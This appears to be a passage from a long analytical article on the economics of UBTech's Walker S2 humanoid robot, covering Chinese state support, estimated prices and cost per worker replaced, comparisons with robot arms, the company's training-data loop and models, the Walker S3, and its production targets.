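Tesla has published no work rate for its Optimus robot, so companies that fear Tesla are reacting to something it hasn't yet shown. Tam also had an obvious interest in the argument, because a robot maker benefits when customers worry about their competitors. Still, he used it to explain why companies buy a robot that he had just described as at most half as productive as a person, and it explains small trial orders quite well.

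### State support

The Chinese government also wants factories to use humanoids. "Embodied intelligence", the Chinese policy term for AI that controls a physical machine, first appeared in the government's annual work report in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 lists it among the industries of the future and calls for ways to increase funding for these industries and share their risks.

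UBTech receives little of this support as direct grants. Its "other income", mainly grants and tax refunds, was 37 million yuan in 2025, less than 2 per cent of its revenue, and 8.3 million in the first half of 2026. These amounts may exclude some help, such as cheap land or loans, but they are tiny compared with 549 million yuan in orders for data centres. If Wang is right about who sponsors such centres, the state helps UBTech mainly by paying for places that buy its robots.

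UBTech and a vocational education society under the Ministry of Education have also started a programme of data collection centres for industrial humanoids, with 28 public colleges taking part in the first stage.

Public customers can pay late. UBTech wrote off or set aside 151 million yuan for doubtful debts in 2025, mainly because of delayed payments from "certain government-related customers". Most of the old debts probably come from other products, since UBTech sold hardly any large humanoids before 2025, but selling robots to public bodies carries the same risk.

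Supporters of the policy can point to electric cars, which state support helped through the years when they were expensive and had a short range. Xinhua cites a Morgan Stanley report that compares China's humanoid industry now with its electric vehicle industry ten years ago. But an early electric car could already do most of what its owner needed, whereas a humanoid that needs frequent help may save a factory no labour.

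Production of humanoids is now growing faster than proven demand from factories. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that China shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, while manufacturers were still putting robots to work on trial lines. *China can build humanoids at scale* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports thousands of orders from the government and private companies, but describes finding enough buyers as the hard part. According to *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026), it remains to be seen whether the robots can work reliably and cheaply enough to justify production on this scale.

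### What a Walker S2 costs

UBTech doesn't appear to publish a Chinese price for the Walker S2, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. Full-size humanoid revenue averaged about 760,000 yuan per robot in 2025 and 640,000 in the first half of 2026. The 16 per cent fall doesn't prove that the Walker S2 got cheaper, because UBTech introduced several other full-size models in 2026.

Services account for little of these amounts. The whole company earned 44 million yuan from services in 2025. Even if all of that had come from large humanoids, the goods would still have brought in about 719,000 yuan per robot. Those goods may include battery stations, software and equipment for data centres, so the robot alone could cost less.

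It could also cost more, because the average includes research models. If UBTech did sell 300 robots for education, its 61 million yuan of education revenue comes to about 203,000 yuan each. The other 779 would have averaged about 975,000 yuan.

The price is much higher abroad. RobotShop lists the Walker S2 at 243,275 dollars, including American tariffs. That is about 1.7 million yuan at the exchange rate the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission used for UBTech's 2025 revenue.

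### The cost of replacing one worker

Suppose a factory pays 640,000 yuan for a robot and uses it for five years. The robot then costs 128,000 yuan a year. The next step is to divide this by the number of workers whose output it matches:

Cost per worker replaced = yearly cost of the robot ÷ workers replaced

The invented robot from the earlier box example takes 50 seconds per box and works 20 hours a day, so it moves 95 per cent as many boxes in a day as a person does in one shift. At 128,000 yuan a year for the robot, the cost per worker replaced is 128,000 ÷ 0.95, or about 135,000 yuan a year. If the robot took 25 seconds per box, it would do the work of 1.9 people, and the cost per worker replaced would fall to about 67,000 yuan.

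These two results don't count the time workers spend helping the robot. At 50 seconds per box, the robot's 72 failures a day take up 72 minutes of a worker's time, or 15 per cent of an eight-hour shift, so the robot replaces 0.80 of a worker. At 25 seconds per box, it fails twice as often and replaces 1.60 workers.

Repairs also cost money. UBTech's spending on repair and maintenance rose from 10.6 million yuan in 2024 to 60.2 million in 2025. The increase works out at about 46,000 yuan for each of the 1,079 large humanoids if all of it went on them, although most had been with customers for only a few months. But the spending figures cover the whole company, and the increase may have nothing to do with humanoids. The table uses a rough guess of 5 per cent of the purchase price a year, or 32,000 yuan.

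| Robot's work | Costs included | Workers replaced | Yearly cost per worker replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds per box, 20 hours a day | Purchase | 0.95 | 135,000 yuan |
| 50 seconds per box, 20 hours a day | Purchase and help | 0.80 | 160,000 yuan |
| 50 seconds per box, 20 hours a day | Purchase, help and repairs | 0.80 | 200,000 yuan |
| 25 seconds per box, 20 hours a day | Purchase | 1.90 | 67,000 yuan |
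| 25 seconds per box, 20 hours a day | Purchase, help and repairs | 1.60 | 100,000 yuan |
| 50 seconds per box, 8 hours a day | Purchase | 0.38 | 337,000 yuan |

Whether any of these amounts is worth paying depends on what a worker costs, which varies widely between Chinese regions and with overtime. If a worker costs the factory 100,000 yuan a year, including social insurance, then the robot, with help and repairs included, costs twice as much for the same work at 50 seconds per box and the same amount at 25 seconds. Halving the robot's price to 320,000 yuan would have the same effect as doubling its speed.

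The number of hours the robot works matters even more. A factory that runs only a day shift pays 337,000 yuan per worker replaced, before the cost of any help or repairs, because the robot stands idle for most of the day. If a factory runs seven days a week and its workers have five-day weeks, the cost per worker replaced falls from 200,000 yuan to about 143,000, though the robot would presumably wear out sooner.

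Five years is also a generous assumption for a machine with no published service life. If the robot lasts three years, the 200,000 yuan becomes 307,000. The table is also based on each failure taking one minute of someone's time. If each took ten minutes, the 72 failures would take 720 minutes a day, or one and a half shifts. The factory would then need more labour with the robot than without it, whatever the robot cost.

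The robot compares better with human workers where wages are higher, which might be one reason Airbus is interested. A European worker who costs 50,000 euros a year costs more than 400,000 yuan, twice as much as the robot at its present speed. But foreign buyers may have to pay more for the robot. At RobotShop's price, including help and repairs, it costs about 76,000 dollars a year per worker replaced. That could still compete with some American wages, provided the robot really worked 20 hours a day.

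These figures exclude electricity, spare batteries, installation and interest. On these assumptions, labour savings alone are unlikely to explain why a Chinese factory would order the robot for box stacking in 2026. They could if the robot became either twice as fast or half as expensive, and also ran through the night.

### A robot arm instead

A factory that wants to save labour on stacking boxes can also buy a conventional robot arm. China accounted for more than half of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024, according to International Federation of Robotics figures cited by the Financial Times. UBTech's customers therefore know the alternative well.

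Suppose an arm and a conveyor also run 20 hours a day and move one box every ten seconds, a modest pace for such a machine. They move 7,200 boxes a day, as many as five people would, while the hypothetical humanoid moves 1,368. The whole installation, including its fence and programming, could cost about 3.4 million yuan, more than five times as much as the humanoid, and still have a lower purchase cost per box.

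If a station has only 1,368 boxes a day to move, rather than 7,200, the arm would be idle most of the time and would be the better purchase only if it cost no more than the humanoid. A factory with five such stations, far apart, might need five arms. A humanoid can walk between stations, but at 50 seconds per box, moving 1,368 boxes at one station would leave it no time to do so.

UBTech argues in its interim results that humanoids are more flexible than conventional equipment, which takes a long time to change over and can do only a narrow range of tasks. These faults are real, but they would have to be severe to outweigh such a large difference in speed. If the product changed once a year and engineers needed two weeks to refit the arm, the factory would lose about 4 per cent of the arm's working time. The arm would have to be idle 81 per cent of the time for its output to fall to the humanoid's.

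UBTech also made this argument for the wheeled Cruzr Y1. On a flat factory floor, a wheeled robot with two arms offers most of the same flexibility and doesn't have to balance on two feet. The Walker S2's legs help mainly with stairs, kerbs and gaps too narrow for a wheeled base.

In its white paper on the robot industry, PwC (2026) expects different types of robot to coexist in China. Conventional robots would do standardised work at fixed stations, and humanoids would be used in special settings where they work with people or use infrastructure built for humans. Box stacking, one of the two tasks Tam named, is often standardised work at a fixed station.

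### Jobs

A robot with 40 per cent of a person's output makes more sense if the factory can't find a worker, because the workstation would otherwise be empty. UBTech says it concentrated on handling, sorting and quality inspection partly because these jobs have high staff turnover and are hard to manage.

High turnover by itself is a weaker reason. A recruit who worked at half speed for the first month and left after six would still produce 92 per cent as much as a trained worker over that period. Recruitment and training add costs, but the robot would have to be much faster than it is now to compete with a series of short-term workers.

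UBTech's founder, Zhou Jian, said at a launch event in 2026 that humanoids would gradually take over most physical and repetitive work within 20 years, according to DIGITIMES's *UBTech CEO says robots will take over most physical jobs* (2026). The article cites growing labour shortages and rising costs in Chinese manufacturing as background.

His forecast may be right. Twenty years is a long time in robotics, and UBTech had sold almost no large humanoids two years before he spoke. But he is the largest shareholder in a company that would profit from such a change, and Tam's figure of 30 to 50 per cent gives little reason to expect it soon. PwC expects some work to change faster, with robots of all kinds fully replacing people in dangerous and heavy physical jobs between 2025 and 2028, and gradually replacing them in repetitive service jobs from 2028 to 2032.

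There is little evidence that the Walker S2 has replaced any workers. UBTech says in its annual results that the robot has "gradually become capable" of taking over specific tasks from people, which is a claim about what the robot can do. Neither the company nor its customers appear to have published a figure for jobs cut or left unfilled because of it.

Even on a generous estimate, UBTech's humanoids would replace few workers. The company sold 2,000 full-size humanoids between January 2025 and June 2026. If all of them stacked boxes in a factory for 20 hours a day, as well as the robot in the example does, they would replace about 1,600 workers after subtracting the people who help them. If half were in data centres and the rest worked a single eight-hour shift, they would do the work of 380 people, before subtracting any helpers. The robots in data centres may even have created jobs, because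 each one under remote control needs an operator.

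## How UBTech means to reach 80 per cent

UBTech told the Financial Times in January 2026 that it hoped to raise the Walker's performance to 80 per cent of a human's by 2027. In the box-stacking example, raising performance from 40 to 80 per cent would cut the robot's cost per worker replaced to about 100,000 yuan a year, roughly what the worker costs.

The target is loosely worded. "By 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of the year. The Irish Times' reprint refers to the "Walker robot", not the Walker S2, so a successor could meet the target. The target also doesn't specify a task, and humanoids at fixed stations already come close to human speed, so UBTech could reach 80 per cent sooner by choosing easier work.

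### What the target demands

If a person moves a box in 20 seconds and neither the person nor the robot makes mistakes, the robot has to move one in 25 seconds to reach 80 per cent of the person's productivity.

| Hourly ratio now | Cycle time now | Seconds to cut | Increase in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67 seconds | 42 | 2.7 times |
| 40% | 50 seconds | 25 | 2 times |
| 50% | 40 seconds | 15 | 1.6 times |

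With a 25-second cycle, the robot has only five seconds more than the person to fit in its second look at the box, its small steps and its pauses to steady itself.

Failures make the target harder to reach. A robot that succeeds in 95 per cent of cycles must complete each cycle in just under 24 seconds. At 75 per cent success it needs less than 19, which is faster than the person. But improving reliability alone helps little, because a robot that takes 50 seconds per box can't exceed 40 per cent of the person's output even if it never fails.

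MERICS lists dexterity, motion control and multifunctional hands as the problems UBTech has to solve. The company is relying mainly on data to solve the first two.

### The data loop

Tam told the Financial Times that more robots in the real world would produce more data, which would help the robots improve "like a circle". UBTECH's interim results for 2026 and Jiao Jichao's interview with 机器之心 that August describe most of the steps:

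1. Robots work at a customer's station and record successes, failures and odd cases, such as a badly tilted bin.
2. Software screens the recordings, and people and software label them.
3. Engineers use the recordings to train the VLA, the network that controls the robots' movements. In the simplest form of this training, the network predicts the robot's next movement from the image, and the training program adjusts it until its predictions match the successful recordings.
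4. Engineers test the new version, partly in simulation.
5. They install it on the robots, which go back to work and record new cases.

Engineers can use a failed cycle to teach the network what a bad grip looks like, though not as an example to copy. They can also ask a remote operator to demonstrate a recovery from the same position. Another method is reinforcement learning, which makes movements that led to success more likely and others less likely. UBTech plans to develop it further for its VLA.

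The company says it has completed the loop for handling boxes, one of the two tasks Tam named. It hasn't published how much faster or more reliable the robots became with each round.

### Thinker, Thinker-WM and Thinker-VLA

Jiao told 机器之心 about three connected models. Thinker is the planning model, and its largest version has 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network.

Thinker-WM is a world model, which predicts what will happen if the robot takes a certain action. If the robot lets go of a box that is only half on the trolley, for example, the model should predict that the box will fall. UBTech's engineers adapt what this large model has learned to a particular task and use it to train a smaller one, a process called distillation, so that real robots need fewer practice attempts. They also use Thinker-WM to generate artificial training examples of situations that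 are rare in factories or too dangerous to repeat.

Thinker-VLA, the smaller model, controls the movements of both Walker and Cruzr robots. It runs on the robot, so it doesn't have to wait for a remote server. According to Jiao, UBTech has raised the model's computing efficiency by 176 per cent and cut the graphics memory that the robot's software needs from 64 to 32 gigabytes. If the 176 per cent refers to speed, a calculation that took 100 milliseconds now takes 36, and the robot can correct its arm movements more often.

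Jiao acknowledged that generated data can't yet fully replace data from real robots. He said it makes up a relatively small share of UBTech's training data, and the world model is used more for prediction and for testing in simulation. One likely reason is that a generated video can look right and still be wrong about how much a carton bends or when it starts to slip, which a robot has to learn in order to grip faster.

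### Why recordings from a slow robot help

A robot that takes 50 seconds per box encounters the same crooked cartons and empty trays as one that takes 25, but half as often. The robot in the box example would record 1,368 successes and 72 failures a day. Most of the successes look alike, so the failures are probably more useful.

A robot that already does useful work supplies recordings as a by-product. Collecting them in a special centre instead is slow. Reuters' *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* describes an April visit to the centre in Liuzhou, southern China, that UBTech equipped under its October 2025 contract with Guangxi. About a dozen people with headsets and hand controllers were guiding some of the centre's more than 100 humanoids through tasks such as sorting crates and packaging noodles. An experienced trainer gets one usable movement from 50 attempts,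 and a novice may need 300. If an attempt takes a minute, the experienced trainer produces about ten usable movements per shift and the novice fewer than two.

But a robot trained on slow recordings mostly learns to move slowly. Playing a recorded movement back at twice the speed requires four times the acceleration, so the box may slip or the robot may lose its balance. The data loop should therefore be better at removing failures and pauses than at speeding up each movement. Removing pauses could still provide most of the improvement UBTech needs if they account for most of the lost time, but the company has not published a breakdown of that time.

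### Where the loop can stall

The loop needs robots that do real work, and there may not be many of them. According to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, more than 80 per cent of the 1,079 full-size humanoids that UBTech sold in 2025 went to industrial settings, a category in which UBTech includes data collection centres. Geely, whose Zeekr brand tested UBTech's humanoids in Ningbo, told Reuters that robotic arms and automated vehicles "handle all key tasks on the active assembly line". Carmakers may also be reluctant to let video of their production lines leave the plant.

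Jiao told Yicai that remote control and labelling also take a lot of human work, and that robot data are more complex than data for self-driving cars. People have to match the different kinds of recording to each other and add labels in three dimensions. He told the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News that data are one of the biggest bottlenecks for these models. UBTech is trying to automate more of the cleaning and labelling, and collects first-person recordings, which can come from people as well as robots.

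The data centres might not last without public money. Three staff members at Liuzhou told Reuters that the project depends on subsidies and has no clear path to profitability, because it is expensive to run and its data sell cheaply.

Failures also become harder to collect as the robots improve. At a 99 per cent success rate, recording 1,000 failures takes 100,000 cycles, or about ten weeks for one robot running 1,440 cycles a day. At 99.9 per cent, it takes nearly two years. A hundred robots could record those 1,000 failures in a week even at the higher rate, so Tam is right that fleet size matters, as long as the robots do similar work.

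Recordings from one station may not help much at another, where the lighting, angles and equipment differ. The analyst Poe Zhao told Reuters that, by industry estimates, the sector has about 500,000 hours of good training data and needs 100 million for robots to achieve "true physical intelligence". A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would need almost 14 years to record the remaining 99.5 million hours.

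UBTech doesn't need that much to stack boxes at 80 per cent of human productivity, because a narrow task needs far less variety. Its founder, Zhou Jian, made a similar distinction at a meeting of Asia-Pacific business leaders in November 2026, Yicai reported. He said that humanoids able to handle a wide range of tasks still need time, given present hardware and models, and that data from specific settings matter most until then.

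### Progress so far

In January 2025 Jiao told People's Daily Online that the handling efficiency of the Walker S1 robots at BYD had doubled since late October 2024. He gave no baseline, so this doubling in under three months does not show that another in two years would be easy. The gain could have been from 10 to 20 per cent of human productivity, for example.

It's also unclear whether each robot became more efficient. In the same statement, Jiao said that BYD's trial had gone from one robot to two working together. If UBTech measured the output of the whole station, the second robot could account for the entire gain. In *UBTECH's Walker S1 Robot prepares for mass rollout in Q2*, Lu reports the same doubling and a 30 per cent improvement in "stability", again without a baseline or definition.

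Early gains also tend to be the easiest. In a robot's first weeks at a new site, engineers can move a badly placed trolley or remove an unnecessary pause, but they can make each fix only once.

A longer comparison is more encouraging. UBTech put the Walker S Lite at 20 per cent of a worker's efficiency in July 2024, and 18 months later Tam put the Walker S2 at 30 to 50 per cent, which is 1.5 to 2.5 times as high. Reaching 80 per cent by the end of 2027 requires multiplying the Walker S2's figure by 1.6 to 2.7 in about 23 months, a similar pace. The two robots' figures aren't strictly comparable, though, so this only makes the target plausible.

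A staff member at the Liuzhou centre told Reuters that the robots there did simple tasks at 20 per cent of a human's speed or output, and might catch up in two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029 counting from the April visit. The robots at Liuzhou practise many jobs, some of them under remote control, so they are probably slower than a robot that repeats one familiar task. The estimate is still useful because it comes from someone who watches the robots every day.

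UBTech doesn't appear to have published a new percentage since January. In August, Jiao told Yicai that a robot's total output over the same eight hours could gradually catch up with a worker's, because robots don't tire. That advantage can't close the gap on its own. If the worker takes an hour of breaks and the robot takes none, a robot that is 40 per cent as productive per working hour produces 46 per cent as much over the shift. It would have to reach 88 per cent per working hour to match the worker's output.

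### Robots on wheels

UBTech's best published work rate is nearly 1,100 boxes of cosmetics an hour, set in the August 2026 demonstration, where one wheeled Cruzr S2 picked the boxes and another changed the bins. Aime, the intern in Figure AI's sorting contest, averaged 1,292 packages an hour, which gives a rough human rate for comparison.

By that standard the picking robot was 85 per cent as productive as a person, or 77 per cent if Aime's breaks added up to an hour. On its own it has more or less reached the 80 per cent target. The result is much lower if one person would do both robots' jobs. If a bin holds 50 boxes and takes 20 seconds to change, a person working at Aime's pace would pick about 1,130 boxes an hour. That is slightly more than the two robots together, so each robot would be about 49 per cent as productive as the person.

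The comparison is loose, because Aime also had to turn each package so its barcode faced down, and he was racing. 机器之心 doesn't report how long the Cruzr robots kept up their speed or how many boxes they dropped.

Wheels remove several of the delays in the Walker S2's cycle. A wheeled robot doesn't have to take small steps or balance on one foot with a load, and its arms work from a steadier base. In another demonstration, a Cruzr S2 took car panels more than a metre long from a rack and fitted their holes onto locating pins to within 1 mm. That would be harder on two legs, because even a slight sway moves the hands by several millimetres.

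For stacking and unstacking, UBTech has introduced a second wheeled model, the Cruzr Y1, which handles bins and cartons of different sizes. *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台* (张 and 刘, 2026) lists two wheeled robots, the Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2, among the humanoids that stack, load and carry materials in UBTech's own factory in Liuzhou. It doesn't mention a Walker in that role, although stacking boxes is one of the two tasks for which Tam gave his figure. Final assembly in the factory relies on collaborative arms, lifting aids and driverless carts, and a separate system manages the tightening of more than 2,000 screws per robot.

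UBTech may therefore reach 80 per cent with a Cruzr before it does with a Walker. A customer with a flat floor would have little reason to mind, but the Cruzr's result wouldn't meet the target the company gave the Financial Times.

### What the Walker S3 changes

UBTech unveiled the Walker S3, a legged robot 174 cm tall, on 29 November 2026. 快科技 and the Shanghai news site The Paper reported its figures the same day, and these relate to different parts of the productivity ratio.

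| Feature | UBTech's figure | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 59.3 kg, 14.29% less | Cycle time, indirectly |
| Computing power | 2,070 trillion operations per second, five to six times as many | Cycle time |
| Recognition accuracy | Up 46% | Success rate and cycle time |
| Movement precision | Up 22% | Success rate |
| Running time | Up to 8 hours | Operating hours |
| Battery swap | 30 seconds | Operating hours |
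| Repair time | Down 76% | Operating hours |
| Adaptation to new tasks | More than 50% more efficient | Time before a new job starts |

More computing power shortens pauses for calculation but doesn't move the arms faster, and the top walking speed is still 2 metres per second. If 10 of the robot's 50 seconds per box were such pauses, a sixfold increase in computing power would cut them to less than 2 seconds, and the robot's hourly output would rise from 40 to 48 per cent of a person's.

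A lighter body puts less strain on the leg motors and is easier to start and stop, but it also makes a heavy load harder to balance. A 15 kg box held 40 cm in front of the lighter robot would shift the combined centre of mass by about 8 cm, compared with 7 cm for the Walker S2.

Reports differ on what became 22 per cent more precise. 快科技 attributes the gain to the hand, while The Paper and Gasgoo attribute it to a stiffer wrist joint. Either would help with small parts more than with boxes. The 46 per cent for recognition more likely refers to the size of the error than to the share of objects that the robot identifies correctly. That share could rise by 46 per cent only if the Walker S2 got nearly a third of objects wrong.

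The eight-hour running time is the most striking number, at two to four times what UBTech itself called typical in July. Its effect on output is small, because the Walker S2 probably loses only between half an hour and two hours a day to battery swaps. Removing nearly all of that time would increase daily output by 2 to 9 per cent and leave the hourly ratio unchanged. The shorter swap adds almost nothing, as the robot would need only three a day. (In its interim results UBTECH gave two minutes for its next industrial model, so the 30 seconds may cover only part of the procedure.)

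Faster repairs could matter more. Cutting the two-day repairs in the earlier example by 76 per cent would raise the robot's availability from 91 to 98 per cent. But UBTech's 76 per cent probably refers only to the repair itself, which is faster because the arms detach quickly, and much of the two days may be spent waiting for an engineer.

Faster adaptation to new tasks helps a factory that changes products often, but it doesn't change the ratio once the robot is working. UBTech also claims that one person can set up the robot without writing code, which would help such a factory too. The robot comes with Thinker-RSI, software that uses recordings from the site to improve the robot's skills and deal with abnormal situations. According to Gasgoo, this greatly reduces the need for people to readjust the robot. If the software works, it would shorten the data loop.

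UBTech gave neither a cycle time nor a task success rate for the Walker S3, the two figures that determine its hourly productivity. Gasgoo notes that customers have yet to confirm its stability on real production lines. Faisal (2026), in *UBTech's Walker S3 Humanoid Works Eight-Hour Shifts and Swaps Batteries*, adds that UBTech announced no price, customer or delivery date. The Walker S2 went from unveiling to mass delivery in four months. If the S3 takes as long, it will reach customers around the end of March 2027, leaving nine months to gather factory data before the latest possible deadline.

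Some of UBTech's other improvements will come too late. A joint venture for robot chips plans to produce its first test chips in 2027 and start mass production in 2028, according to Yicai.

### 10,000 robots

UBTech's production targets matter to the 80 per cent because a larger fleet could record more data. The company has stated them in several ways:

| Date | Target | Which robots |
|---|---|---|
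| November 2025 | Capacity of 5,000 a year by 2026 and 10,000 by 2027 | Industrial humanoids |
| January 2026 | 10,000 produced by the end of 2026 | Not specified |
| August 2026 | Capacity of 10,000 reached in 2026 | Walker, Cruzr and U1 |

The first target comes from UBTECH's press release on the Walker S2, the second from the Financial Times and the third from Tam's remarks to Yicai. Between November and January, the company seems to have either brought the 10,000 target forward by a year or changed it from capacity to actual production. Marco Wang of Interact Analysis called the company's targets "very ambitious" at the time, while Kelvin Lau of Daiwa thought them feasible.

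By August the total apparently included the U1, a companion robot that doesn't work in factories. Zhou said in June that U1 orders had passed 10,000 and that UBTech would try to deliver them in 2026 (王, 2026, *优必选CEO周剑：超仿生人形机器人订单破万*). The company could therefore reach 10,000 humanoids without making any more box-stacking robots. Conversations with U1 owners might improve UBTech's language models, but they won't improve how a Walker grips cartons.

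The industrial robots come from the new factory in Liuzhou, which held its opening ceremony on 12 September 2026. Xinhua reports that the factory can complete one robot every ten minutes. At that pace, one eight-hour shift produces 48 robots, and 10,000 take about 208 working days. The planned capacity of more than 10,000 a year is therefore well within what the factory is designed to make, though actual output depends on whether it reaches that pace and UBTech finds enough buyers.

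However, the Liuzhou factory opened late for 2026 production. UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of the year. To build the other 9,079 needed to reach 10,000 for the year, the factory would have had to run at full pace for nearly 14 hours a day, every day from its opening until the end of December.

UBTech's revenue target for 2026 also implies fewer industrial robots. Jiao told Yangcheng Evening News that the company was aiming for 4 to 5 billion yuan. If its other businesses earned as much in the second half as in the first, humanoids would have to bring in another 2.1 to 3.1 billion yuan. At the first half's average of 640,000 yuan each, that would take 3,200 to 4,800 robots, with fewer industrial ones if part of the money came from the U1, which starts at 119,800 yuan.

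Jiao told the newspaper that shipment totals mean little in themselves, and that what matters is whether customers use the robots, get value from them and order more. He said some industrial customers had begun to reorder, and he expected industrial use to start growing quickly in 2027 or 2028. He didn't name the customers or say how many robots they had bought.
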